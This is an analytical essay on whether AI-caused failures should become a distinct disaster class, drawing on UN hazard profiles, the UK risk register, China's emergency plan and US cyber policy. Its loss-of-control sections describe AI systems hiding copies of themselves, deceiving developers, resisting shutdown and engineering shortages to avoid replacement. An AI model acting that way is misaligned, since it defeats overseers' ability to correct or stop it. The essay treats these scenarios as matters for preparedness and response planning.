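# Should AI-caused failures be a new class of disaster in emergency planning?

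## How emergency planners classify disasters and what a category does

Emergency planning is the work that governments, public services and companies do to prepare for floods, epidemics, industrial accidents, cyberattacks and similar events. Planners sort these events into categories. An event's category helps determine which organisation studies the danger, who leads the response and which budget pays for the damage.

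Hospitals, banks, power companies and public offices increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI), software that works out from data how to produce predictions, text, decisions or actions. Some people want failures caused by these systems to be a separate class of disaster. Others think that the categories for cyber incidents and infrastructure failures already cover them, or that AI is better treated as something that makes other hazards worse. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "category", which has several different meanings in emergency planning.

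### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and disaster

The standard vocabulary comes from the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016). It defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the situation of people, buildings and other assets located where a hazard can reach them. *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017), from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm.

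When a river rises after a week of rain, the high water is the hazard. Homes on the flood plain are exposed to it. Among them, a bungalow whose owner cannot walk unaided is more vulnerable than a third-floor flat. If the river floods only empty meadows, the hazard has occurred, but nobody would call it a disaster. A disaster is a serious disruption of a community or society that may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. For example, a flooded town might run out of boats and dry beds and have to ask neighbouring towns for help.

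The UN experts set no minimum size, so a disaster can be local and brief. People often use "emergency" interchangeably with "disaster", but "emergency" also covers events that don't seriously disrupt a community, such as a chemical spill that the fire brigade clears in an afternoon.

These definitions can easily include software. Human activities count as hazards, and the working group lists technological hazards next to biological and geological ones. The concept of exposure fits software less well, because the UN definition refers to hazard-prone areas. That makes sense for a river, but exposure to a faulty computer system depends on who uses it, and its users may live on several continents.

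### The international list of hazards

In 2015 UN member states adopted the Sendai Framework, an agreement on reducing disaster losses from both natural and human-made hazards. No standard list of these hazards existed at the time, so in 2019 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, convened a working group to write one. The group listed 302 hazards, and specialists described each in a short reference sheet called a Hazard Information Profile. The revised list in UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) has 281 hazards in eight types.

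PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) groups its entries by type of hazard: biological (83), meteorological and hydrological (53), technological (50), chemical (27), geological (25), environmental (24), extraterrestrial (10) and societal (9). Each profile contains a definition, synonyms, a scientific description and, where they exist, a way of measuring the hazard, a relevant treaty and a coordinating agency. It also gives examples of the hazard's triggers, the harm it does and how people monitor it.

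The number of conceivable hazards is more or less infinite, so the working group needed a filter. It kept a hazard only if it passed all three of the tests that appear in the UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025):

- it has the potential to affect a community;
- it has measurable components in space and time;
- people can take measures against it, both beforehand and afterwards.

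The group also left out compound and cascading hazards, complex human activities that can't be reduced to one or a few hazards, and underlying risk drivers such as climate change, which make other hazards more likely or severe. "AI" as a general worry would be hard to fit to the second test, but a specific event, such as an automated controller shutting down part of a power grid, has a place, a beginning and an end.

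The exclusion of drivers is applied less strictly than it is written. Sea level rise, deforestation and antimicrobial resistance all have profiles, although the UN General Assembly's experts had already said that many environmental hazards, including the first two, might better be called drivers. The line between a hazard and a driver is partly a matter of convention.

In 2025, the editors merged the first edition's four tsunami profiles, which were separated by whether an earthquake, a volcano or a landslide had set off the wave. They did so because a tsunami has the same characteristics and impacts for the list's users whatever triggers it. That year, the chemists gave ammonium nitrate its own profile because of the number and scale of past explosions, but left phosphine under the general heading of toxic gases because its accidents tend to be much smaller. Applied to AI, this reasoning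 would put a blackout caused by an AI system under the same entry as any other blackout, but would justify a separate entry for AI-caused failures if there were a long enough record of large accidents.

None of the 281 entries or the 2021 profiles names AI. The closest entries are seven cyber hazards (malware, data breaches, advanced persistent threats, denial of service, supply chain attacks, cyberbullying and phishing) and a few infrastructure hazards, such as power outage and critical infrastructure failure. The first edition had a profile for misconfigured software, but in 2025 the editors merged it and four others into four new profiles, all of which describe deliberate acts. Software faults that don't involve an attacker therefore no longer have their own entry.

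Adding an entry would be administratively easy. Each new code has two letters for the type, two digits for the cluster and two for the hazard, and the editors left the sequence open for later additions. Cyber hazards run from TL0101 to TL0107, so an eighth could be added without changing the existing codes. Space debris and tunnel failure were both added to the list in 2025.

A profile has modest practical uses. UNDRR uses the profiles' hazard names in its system for tracking disaster losses and in the database where countries report progress under the Sendai Framework. Officials in the Maldives matched local words for hazards to the profiles, reviewed the country's hazards of concern against its disaster statistics, and drew on the result for the national strategy for 2024–2030. But having a profile for a hazard does not release funding or put anyone in charge of it.

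### National risk registers

A national risk register is a government's list of the dangers it thinks it should prepare for. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of a fuller document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The public register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials assess each risk. They write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate its likelihood over the next five years, or over two years if the risk is malicious, because such threats change faster. They then score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on its most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential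 services and the economy. Panels from industry, local bodies, charities and universities challenge the results.

In the scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. The scenario has a likelihood of 5 to 25% and the top impact score. Having figures matters more than their exact values, because a supermarket chain can use them to check whether it would stay open with that many staff off sick. It could not do this with a general warning about disease.

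Canada uses a similar process. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* sets out five steps in which officials identify threats, write scenarios of cause and consequence, estimate probability and severity, compare the results, and decide what to do about the risks.

British officials also distinguish acute risks, which are discrete emergencies such as floods or terrorist attacks, from chronic risks, which are continuing challenges that build over years. The register scores only acute risks. A separate document, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 chronic risks, including AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include AI loss of control, a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. The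 Cabinet Office minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in an answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and already treats AI as a chronic risk.

AI can still enter the register through acute risks. The owner of each acute risk must give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in it and make it worse. The 2026 edition also adds an acute risk called "digital resilience failure", for which officials drew on the global IT outage of July 2024. A large outage that began with an AI system could plausibly fall under it, although officials did not write it specifically with AI in mind.

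### Plans, annexes and lead agencies

Preparing for a risk, once it has been scored, takes a plan that sets out who will do what and with which resources. Much of the work is the same in any disaster, such as warning the public, opening shelters and treating the injured. All-hazards planning covers these shared tasks in a general plan and uses hazard-specific annexes for whatever else a particular kind of hazard requires. A flood annex might give the river level at which wardens start knocking on doors and list the streets that flood first. A radiation annex would cover iodine tablets and contamination checks.

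The UK Government plans for consequences that many risks share because, according to its guide, it cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold. The general plan needs an annex only when the cause of an emergency changes what responders have to do.

Plans also need someone responsible for them. In Britain the Cabinet Office gives each type of emergency a lead government department, usually the one that already makes policy in the area. The lead department's duties cover identifying and assessing the risk, prevention, preparation, response and recovery. *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (UK Government, August 2023) lists 46 numbered types of emergency but does not sort them by a single principle.

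In some rows, the cause determines which department leads. The environment department led the response to floods in England, and the housing department took over for recovery. For cyberattacks and major software failures, the lead depends on the sector disrupted. The Treasury leads if financial services stop, and the energy department leads if electricity does. Severe space weather combines the two approaches. The Met Office, the national weather service, identifies and assesses the risk, but different departments lead the response for satellites, aviation and the electricity network. Having one body monitor the hazard while several others deal with its effects would suit AI failures better than a single lead for everything, because AI failures could affect almost any sector.

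AI does not appear in any row, though officials withheld a few risk types on national security grounds. If it is unclear who should lead in an emergency, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on whom to choose and coordinates the response until a department takes over.

### Four things that "a new class" can mean

Some categories also have legal effects. A disaster declaration is a formal act by a government that releases emergency powers, money or both. In the United States, a governor usually signs an order naming the affected area (Associated Press, 2026). The order activates state agencies such as the National Guard, suspends state rules that would hinder the response and lets the state arrange help from other states. It is also a necessary first step towards federal money. The president can declare a disaster based on the governor's request and a damage assessment by the Federal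 Emergency Management Agency. Which events qualify depends on how the statutes define an emergency.

Someone who wants AI failures to become a new class of disaster may therefore be asking for a change at any of four levels.

| Level | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An entry in a hazard list | Experts convened by international bodies | The hazard has an agreed name, and countries can record losses under it |
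| 2. A scenario in a national risk assessment | Government officials, with outside reviewers | Planners have a scored worst case to prepare for |
| 3. A plan or annex with a lead agency | Central government (in Britain, the Cabinet Office names the lead) | A particular body answers for preparation and response |
| 4. A legal trigger | Legislators write the test; a governor, president or minister applies it | Emergency powers, money or both become available |

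River flooding has a place at all four, but many hazards do not. Snakebite and cyberbullying both have international profiles, but a governor is unlikely to declare a disaster over either. An event that nobody has listed may still unlock emergency powers if its effects meet the legal test.

The levels are partly linked. The UK Government assigns a lead department to plan for each risk in its national assessment, so adding a new acute scenario at level two should also give it an owner at level three. An international profile creates no such obligation. The levels also differ in effort, since level one needs a panel of experts and an unused number, while level four may need an act of parliament. A person can consistently support including an AI scenario in the risk register and oppose a new emergency law.

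### Which events would count

A category also needs a definition of what it covers. The most widely discussed definitions come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), by OECD staff members Perset and Aranda, proposed a graded set of terms after a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws.

- An AI hazard is an event, a circumstance or a chain of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident through the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Near misses count.
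- An AI incident is such an event that does lead, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights or the legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or to property, communities or the environment.
- A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of those rights or duties, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.
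- An AI disaster is a serious AI incident that disrupts how a community or society functions, to a degree that may strain or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

The last definition follows those of UNDRR and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, which makes it easy to connect to existing disaster policy. The other definitions fit less well. In the UN's vocabulary, a "hazard" is a process or activity that may do damage, whereas the OECD term also covers a particular event that nearly did. The lowest category, "AI incident", is broad enough to include training a model on copyrighted text, which no emergency planner will ever need to respond to. The infrastructure test for a serious incident requires "irreversible" disruption, but engineers can usually restore a power network. A three-day blackout might therefore fail that test and count as serious only if it caused deaths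 or serious harm to communities.

The word "use" in Perset and Aranda's definition of an AI disaster poses the largest difficulty for emergency planning, because they extend it to intentional misuse. Under their definition, a terrorist using a capable chatbot could cause an AI disaster. The term "AI-caused failure" is narrower and covers only events in which an AI system's malfunction or unintended action is a main cause of harm.

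Suppose a city loses power for two days. If an AI system that balances the network misread its data and disconnected the lines, the outage is an AI-caused failure. If a criminal used an AI model to write the malware that disconnected them, it is misuse, and the police can look for a culprit. Emergency managers may also use an AI forecast to decide where to send generators. In that case, AI is part of the response and not a cause of the outage. But if the forecast is badly wrong and a hospital goes without a generator, a second failure, this one caused by AI, has happened within the first emergency.

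The line is hardest to draw for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human supervision. An agent that breaks into another company's network during a permitted task, without being told to, has failed in the sense used here. To the company whose network was breached, this looks just like an attack by a human hacker. Responders may be unable to tell the two apart in the first hours, when someone has to decide which plan to use and which agency to call.

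## The case for a separate class of AI disaster

Planners normally sort human-made emergencies by whether somebody meant to do harm. An AI agent that breaks into a network without being told to fits this split badly. Nobody meant harm, but the agent picked a target and found a way in, which doesn't happen in an ordinary accident such as a burst pipe or a server crash. Supporters of a separate class of AI disaster expect such events to become more dangerous and think plans written for accidents or crimes won't fit them.

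### Loss of control as a class of its own

Ali Asgary, a professor of disaster and emergency management, made this argument to a general audience in 2023, in York University's *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards*. He and his colleagues had used AI to predict and detect hazards for some 20 years. He thought the technology had itself become a possible source of risk, on a scale that emergency managers should plan for.

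Asgary starts with the familiar split between unintentional and intentional hazards. Unintentional AI hazards come from human error or technical failure, and he expects them in transport, electricity, finance, farming, health care and mining. Intentional ones come from people who use AI to harm others or gain something unlawfully. He says this split may not be sufficient and adds a new class for AI that overtakes human control and decision-making. Either an accident or a deliberate act could set off such an event, so sorting by intent would put similar emergencies in different classes.

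Asgary's new class would include only events in which people lose the power to decide. He would still count a train crash caused by a faulty AI controller as an unintentional hazard, along with other technical failures. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still handle most AI-caused failures under existing plans for rail accidents and power cuts.

He also complained that AI was missing from risk matrices, the grids on which planners rate each hazard by its frequency and consequences. Organisations had begun to assess their own use of AI, but public guidelines dealt mainly with biased algorithms and violations of individual rights. He noted that the World Economic Forum's 2023 report on global risks did not mention AI. His complaint about AI being left out is now dated, at least in Britain, where the government lists AI as a chronic risk.

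An AI takeover is hard to place on a risk matrix because it has never happened and so has no frequency. It could still count as high-risk under the rule Asgary describes, since high consequences alone are enough. But the same rule would admit any catastrophe someone can imagine. British officials avoid this problem by excluding highly unlikely extremes from their scenarios. A planner would therefore want some reason to think a takeover is plausible. For this, Asgary relied in 2023 mostly on warnings from AI experts, including an open letter that called for a moratorium on further development.

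### Six assumptions that AI could break

A more detailed version of the case has six premises. Each conflicts with an assumption that emergency planners usually make, although each also has a precedent among existing hazards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) provides much of the material, and other writers on AI emergencies have added points about shared software, private ownership and uncertain causes.

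An AI system that causes a disaster may adapt to the response. Floodwater runs downhill whatever responders do, so a plan that worked in the last flood has a fair chance of working in the next. Gruetzemacher describes AI systems that could anticipate countermeasures, hide copies of themselves on other machines or persuade people to help them. If he is right, even a public warning ("the network in this district will go down at six") could help the system that responders are trying to stop. He cites experiments in which AI systems schemed, deceived their developers or resisted shutdown. These experiments make the premise credible, but laboratory tests can't show how well a system would do against a national emergency response.

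Terrorists and hackers are the closest comparison to an AI system that adapts to the emergency response, since they also change their methods when the authorities change theirs. Planners already know how to keep parts of a plan secret and how to work alongside the police. With an AI system, though, there may be no suspect to arrest or negotiate with, and switching off one copy may leave others running.

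Speed causes a different problem. A typical emergency plan leaves time for somebody to notice a danger, tell a superior, get a decision and warn the public. Gruetzemacher thinks some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Earthquakes are just as fast, but nobody has to decide how to stop them. A cascading blackout is a better comparison, because each line that trips overloads the next within seconds, and engineers deal with this by fitting devices that disconnect equipment automatically. Not all AI failures would be this fast. Gruetzemacher's framework also includes "slow capture", in which institutions lose control over many years as they come to depend on AI and their staff forget how to work without it. In British terms that would be a chronic risk, and an emergency plan would be the wrong tool for it.

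Most plans also assume that an emergency happens in a particular place. Police put up a cordon, residents leave the area inside it, and the local authority takes charge. An AI system may run in several data centres at once, far from the people it harms. Gruetzemacher argues that a country could manage a major incident involving widely distributed systems only with other countries' cooperation or by violating their sovereignty. Pandemics also cross borders, but the World Health Organization can declare an international emergency for them under rules that countries agreed in advance. AI has no equivalent. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that no operational criteria exist for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national handling. The effects of an AI failure can still be local, however. If one cuts off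 a town's water, for example, responders still have to send tankers to that town.

The fourth premise is that copies of one model can fail everywhere at once. Emergency services rely on help from neighbouring areas and on backups that don't share the main system's faults. If two neighbouring ambulance services use the same model to dispatch vehicles, a fault in it could leave neither able to help the other. A shared fault is already present wherever the model is used, so towns may not get the warning they would get from a disease spreading from one town to the next.

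The obvious precedent is the global IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks on the same day. Engineers could identify the cause, a single change sent to many computers. An AI model's faults may instead depend on what its users type or what its sensors detect, in which case identical copies would fail together only if they met the same conditions. The premise that copies would fail together is therefore strongest for a bad update or a common trigger, such as an unusual heatwave that causes errors in every copy of a forecasting model, and weaker for a chatbot's everyday errors.

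Governments may also depend on private companies to stop an AI-caused failure. They own fire engines and can close roads, but the developer of an AI model, or the company that rents out the computers it runs on, usually has the access controls, the activity logs and the engineers who understand them. A plan that assumes responders have their own tools would fail. During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the US government similarly directed the response but depended on BP and its contractors for the equipment and skills to seal the well. In Gruetzemacher's mildest class of incident, the developer could easily end the event without outside help. A worse possibility is that nobody can shut the model down, because its developer has published it for anyone to download and can't recall the copies.

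Finally, responders may not know the cause of a failure for days, although they need at least a rough idea of it to choose a plan. Public-health officials face this problem regularly. When a severe strain of E. coli spread in Germany in 2011, officials first suspected Spanish cucumbers, and investigators later traced it to sprouts. Doctors could treat patients in the meantime, and engineers could likewise run a hospital on generators without knowing why the power had failed. Switching the normal system back on would be harder, because doing so could restart the problem if an AI system had caused it.

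Since all six features have precedents, the case for a new class depends on how they combine. A hacker adapts but works mostly at human speed, and a virus crosses borders but can't respond to government announcements. An AI system with all six features would leave planners with no single existing plan to copy. But few events would have all six. A hospital model that misjudges patients may fail in many places and confuse staff for days, but it doesn't resist being turned off. The argument therefore supports a class for loss of control, much as Asgary proposed, better than one for AI-caused failures in general. It is also an argument about what could happen, and the AI incidents of 2026 are a separate test of how much already has.

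### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

Several groups, including the US research organisation RAND, have proposed ways of responding if people lose control of an AI system. Gruetzemacher, who considers only catastrophic cases, separates those where regaining control would be impossible from those where it would be extremely costly. He sees no point in a response plan for the first kind and recommends working to prevent them instead. He divides the second kind into adversarial and accidental cases.

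In an adversarial loss of control, an advanced AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. An accidental loss of control results from how systems and institutions interact, not from a strategy. For example, many agents might interact too quickly for anyone to supervise them, or compete so hard for electricity or money that they exhaust the supply before people can step in. Gruetzemacher also counts slow capture as accidental.

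He wants different responses because the two kinds of event end differently. An accident of this sort stops once somebody breaks the links between the systems, but an adversarial system keeps working against the response and may resume when the restrictions end.

Suppose several cities use AI systems to buy their electricity, and the systems begin to outbid one another until supplies run short. If this is an accident, an automatic rule can disconnect them from the market. Engineers can then work out what happened and perhaps reconnect them the same evening. But suppose one of the systems is causing the shortage to stop its operators from replacing it, and has left copies of itself elsewhere. Reconnecting it that evening would give it another chance to cause a shortage. Officials would have to keep it offline until they were confident they had found the copies, which might take weeks.

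For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cutoffs set up in advance and quick to reset. Examples include the rules that halt US stock trading when prices fall rapidly and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. Civil planners would have to agree on the triggers, decide which services could be cut off without a human decision, and make sure enough people could do the work by hand for a few hours. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could start on this now with fairly little political difficulty, because power grids and financial markets already use similar devices.

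He recommends escalation for adversarial cases, in which officials take increasingly severe steps and people higher in government authorise each one. A step stays in force until somebody verifies that the threat is gone. This is politically harder to arrange than a circuit breaker, because planners would need a clear chain of authority that includes national-security officials and would have to prepare the public for an outage with no known end.

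The response could also do great damage. In Gruetzemacher's mildest class of incident, officials place no significant restrictions on infrastructure. In the middle class, they might cut off parts of the network or close groups of data centres. The most severe class involves widespread shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as power, which could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. As a rule of thumb, he considers a measure justified once the incident does about as much harm as the measure would.

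Under this rule, ordinary preparedness would reduce suffering and also influence whether the government dared to cut the network. If shops and hospitals in a region could manage for a month without digital ordering, cutting the network would do less harm, so leaders could justify it sooner. In a flood, by contrast, food stocks reduce suffering but have no effect on the water. Gruetzemacher would begin with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although he says that no state has acted on their findings. He also lists medicines, power and plans for keeping government running. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for these preparations, and he thinks it is unclear to the public whether its plans would survive the loss of infrastructure across the whole country.

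Much of this gives little support to a separate class. A month's supply of food is as useful after a severe solar storm as after an AI incident. The more distinctive demand is that officials keep services off even after engineers can restore them. Even that has a rough precedent in pandemic lockdowns, which governments kept in place because lifting them early could have let infections rise again. An AI annex could draw on that experience, but it would need its own test for when reconnection is safe.

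Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not cover how to detect or verify a loss of control, and he calls the distinction between circuit breakers and escalation underdeveloped. He also does not explain how responders would recognise which kind of incident they faced, although the choice of response depends on it. According to the sixth premise, this information will be missing in the first few days. He says accidental coordination between many AI systems could resemble a deliberate attack. Officials who mistook an adversarial system for an accident would reconnect it too early, while those who made the opposite mistake could leave a city without services for weeks unnecessarily.

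### What China has put in its national emergency plan

Supporters of a separate class can point to China, where AI now appears in the main national emergency plan. In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a new National Emergency Response Plan to replace the one from 2005. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the plan's main content as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*.

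AI comes up once, in a passage about monitoring. Local authorities and government departments must improve how they monitor many subjects, including the weather, earthquakes, infectious diseases, food and drug safety, unusual financial movements, network data security and "artificial intelligence security". (The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.) They must share information, look for early signs of an emergency, and recommend warnings and other measures.

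In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a decision to classify AI incidents alongside natural disasters, and as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. Other Chinese documents give some support to the second claim, but the first goes further than the plan's wording, because the monitoring list also includes traffic conditions and the movement of people, which are not types of disaster.

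The plan's actual classification, in an earlier passage, has four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social security incidents (events such as terrorism, crime and unrest). None of them mentions AI. The nearest entries are cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents, which the plan counts as accidents. The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates the response to those three, but the plan does not name a lead body for AI. The country's emergency law, which the legislature revised in 2024, defines an emergency using the same four classes, with no separate one for AI (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024).

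China's plan has therefore reached roughly the first of the four levels at which a government can recognise a hazard. AI security is on an official list and there is a duty to monitor it, which is more than an international hazard profile provides. The published plan gives it no scored scenario, lead agency or legal trigger of its own. The law covers sudden events in four classes, including accidents, if they cause or may cause serious harm to society, so officials could still use emergency powers after an AI failure if they treated it as an accident.

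Some of the plan's procedures would suit an AI emergency poorly. For the most serious events, the province where the event happens normally directs the response, and a higher authority takes over if the province can't cope. Officials issue warnings in four colours and announce which areas they apply to. Other provisions are more flexible. Officials must raise the level of response decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous, and the leadership can create a new national command body if needed. The public health class includes outbreaks of illness with an unknown cause. Xinhua's text has no similar entry for computer systems that fail for unknown reasons, but the health entry shows that planners can prepare for an emergency before anyone has identified its source.

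Three days after the plan's release, the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session that placed AI risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention and food safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Concordia AI is a social enterprise that follows Chinese AI policy. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told another session that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The national plan for 2026–2030 repeats this language almost word for word, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

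The most practical document came from TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity and AI standards. Its September 2025 guidelines cover how providers of generative AI services should handle emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes three types of incident in the guidelines: harmful content, data breaches or tampering, and cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues count ten categories, which TC260 took from an existing national standard. The guidelines have four levels of severity, the highest of which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Companies are expected to form response teams, hold drills, monitor their systems, suspend a service if necessary and report significant incidents to regulators.

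These guidelines cover part of what a hazard-specific annex would need, but they are meant for companies. They closely resemble China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents and don't deal with loss of control, where the case for a separate class is strongest. The October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that promises more risk monitoring and safety oversight, but Concordia AI found no new binding obligations for developers in it.

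In China, AI specialists have paid more attention to loss of control than emergency planners have. Zhang and colleagues note that TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework added "prevent loss of control" as a principle in 2025. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the country's AI regulator flagged the same risk in September 2026, and a third version of the framework appeared that month. A Chinese government summary of a June 2026 emergency-management plan lists five core tasks, none specific to AI, including controlling risks at their source and strengthening local preparedness.

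## The case that existing categories already cover AI failures

If a large AI failure struck a Chinese city, officials would probably handle it as an accident. Defenders of the existing categories see nothing wrong with this. They think a separate category is worthwhile only if it changes what responders do, and responders mostly deal with the damage, such as a hospital without power or a district without water. Plans for that damage already exist. Any extra steps needed because AI was the cause could go into an annex or into governments' existing plans for cyber incidents.

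### Why planners prepare for effects first

The reasoning behind all-hazards planning draws heavily on the work of E. L. Quarantelli, an American sociologist who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963. In *Ten Criteria for Evaluating the Management of Community Disasters* (1997), he separated the demands that a hazard creates from those that the response creates. A flood creates a need for sandbags and boats, and a chemical leak creates a need for decontamination. In both cases, the organisations that respond also have to share information, find out what has happened, send people and equipment to the right places and agree on who decides what.

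A town has to do much the same things after a tornado as after a gas explosion, so it can prepare for them once and practise them in any exercise. Although skill with sandbags is no use in a chemical leak, a radio channel that the police and the ambulance service both know how to use helps there as well as in a flood.

After an AI system fails, two agencies might send generators to the same clinic while a nursing home gets none. A separate plan for AI failures would not prevent that mistake. It could also delay the response, because staff would have to decide whether AI was the cause before they knew which plan to use. Supporters of a separate class point out that the cause may stay unknown for days, but this counts against their proposal, because staff can follow a general plan without knowing the cause.

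Quarantelli's distinction fits AI less neatly in one respect. Unlike a river, an AI model could be part of the emergency response, since a dispatch centre might use the same model that has just failed at the power company. But storms and cyberattacks can also knock out responders' phones and computers, and the usual backups of paper records, radios and staff who have practised with both would work here too.

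### What the tsunami merger implies

The merged tsunami profiles in the UN list are a model for classifying disasters by effect, because a harbour master has to get people uphill whatever caused the wave.

The UNDRR and International Science Council editors also combined their earthquake entries. The first edition had separate entries for shaking caused by volcanoes and by human activities such as filling reservoirs, underground explosions and shale exploration. The new edition has one earthquake profile that covers both natural and human causes. Readers can still find the triggers in each profile, which has a section on what drives the hazard and a diagram of other hazards that can set it off. Under this approach, the power outage profile would include an AI malfunction as one more possible trigger.

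Geologists distinguish at least 19 categories of landslide, so the editors wrote a general landslide profile and kept some of the detail by putting individual categories under it. Planners could likewise add an entry for AI under a general profile for software failure if they found they needed one.

A tsunami's trigger does matter for warning people. In December 2018, part of the Anak Krakatau volcano in Indonesia slid into the sea, and the resulting wave killed more than 400 people. Indonesia's warning system relied on detecting earthquakes and gave no alert. People needed to reach high ground, as in any other tsunami, but officials would have needed different instruments to detect the wave in advance. The merger is therefore a good precedent for putting AI failures under existing response plans, but a poorer one for leaving AI out of monitoring and prevention.

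The editors also didn't apply the tsunami rule to cyber hazards, which they sorted by method of attack. The list therefore has no entry for software that fails without an attacker, which weakens the claim that it already covers AI failures. Restoring a general entry for software failure would close most of this gap without mentioning AI.

### A two-day power cut with three possible causes

A storm, a cyberattack or an AI failure could each leave a region of a million people without electricity for 48 hours in winter. The storm could bring down the lines. Hackers could break into the power company's control network and open the switches. An AI control system could misread its sensors, disconnect healthy lines and cut them off again each time an operator reconnected them.

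A major grid failure could disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and health care, according to a 2018 report by the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council that Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, cites. These effects follow from the loss of electricity, so most of the emergency work is identical in all three versions:

- get generators and fuel to hospitals, and check on people who use medical machines at home;
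- keep water pumps and sewage works running, or bring in tankers;
- free people from lifts and direct traffic where the signals are dead;
- open heated shelters with food and charging points;
- keep phone masts running after their batteries go flat;
- tell the public what to expect, by radio if necessary;
- decide which districts get power back first;
- run a joint control room and find relief staff for the second night.

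The differences mainly concern the power company and the people investigating the cause.

| Task | Storm | Cyberattack | Faulty AI control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Crews look for damaged lines | Investigators trace the intruders and preserve evidence | Engineers compare the system's readings and commands with the real state of the grid |
| Restore power | Repair the lines once the wind drops | Isolate and rebuild the affected computers | Remove the system from control and run the grid by hand |
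| Bring in outside help | Line crews from other regions | Police, intelligence agencies and security specialists | The developer's engineers, who may also hold the logs |
| Prevent a repeat | Watch the forecast | Check whether the intruders still have access | Find out what set off the error and warn other users of the system |
| Return to normal | When repairs are complete | When investigators are confident that the intruders are out | When tests show that the system is safe to reconnect |

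A shelter manager could ignore this table. For the power company, an annex would cover most of the last column, and some of the preparation has already begun for other reasons. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's networks and essential services, launched CI Fortify, guidance for companies that run infrastructure.

*CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Collins, 2026) describes the initiative's two aims, isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting the equipment that runs physical processes from suppliers, telephone networks and office systems while continuing to serve customers. Recovery means restoring damaged systems while still cut off. According to POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, operators should be able to run safely in isolation for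 "weeks to months" and should practise switching to manual control. CISA wrote the guidance with hostile states in mind, but says that the same measures help with natural disasters, communications outages and routine system failures. An electricity company that had practised manual control in case of a cyberattack would also be much better prepared for a faulty AI controller.

An existing emergency plan would still need some instructions specific to AI. If the AI controller runs in a supplier's data centre, isolating the company's control network cuts it off, and operators have to be ready to take over immediately. If it runs inside that network, isolation leaves the faulty system connected to the switches. An annex should therefore cover where each AI system runs, how to disconnect it and how to work without it. These technical instructions would fill a few pages and hardly require a new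 class of disaster.

Two problems would be harder to solve in an annex. Neighbouring power companies may use the same controller, and somebody has to decide whether they should switch it off before it fails there too. Switching it off could make a working grid harder to run. The affected company may also need the developer's logs in the middle of the night, and although an annex can list the developer's phone number, a contract or law has to require somebody to answer it.

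### How the United States fits AI into its cyber plans

The United States has mostly chosen to handle AI incidents through its existing cyber arrangements. These date from July 2016, when President Obama issued *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41). It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, networks, data or computer-controlled infrastructure. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

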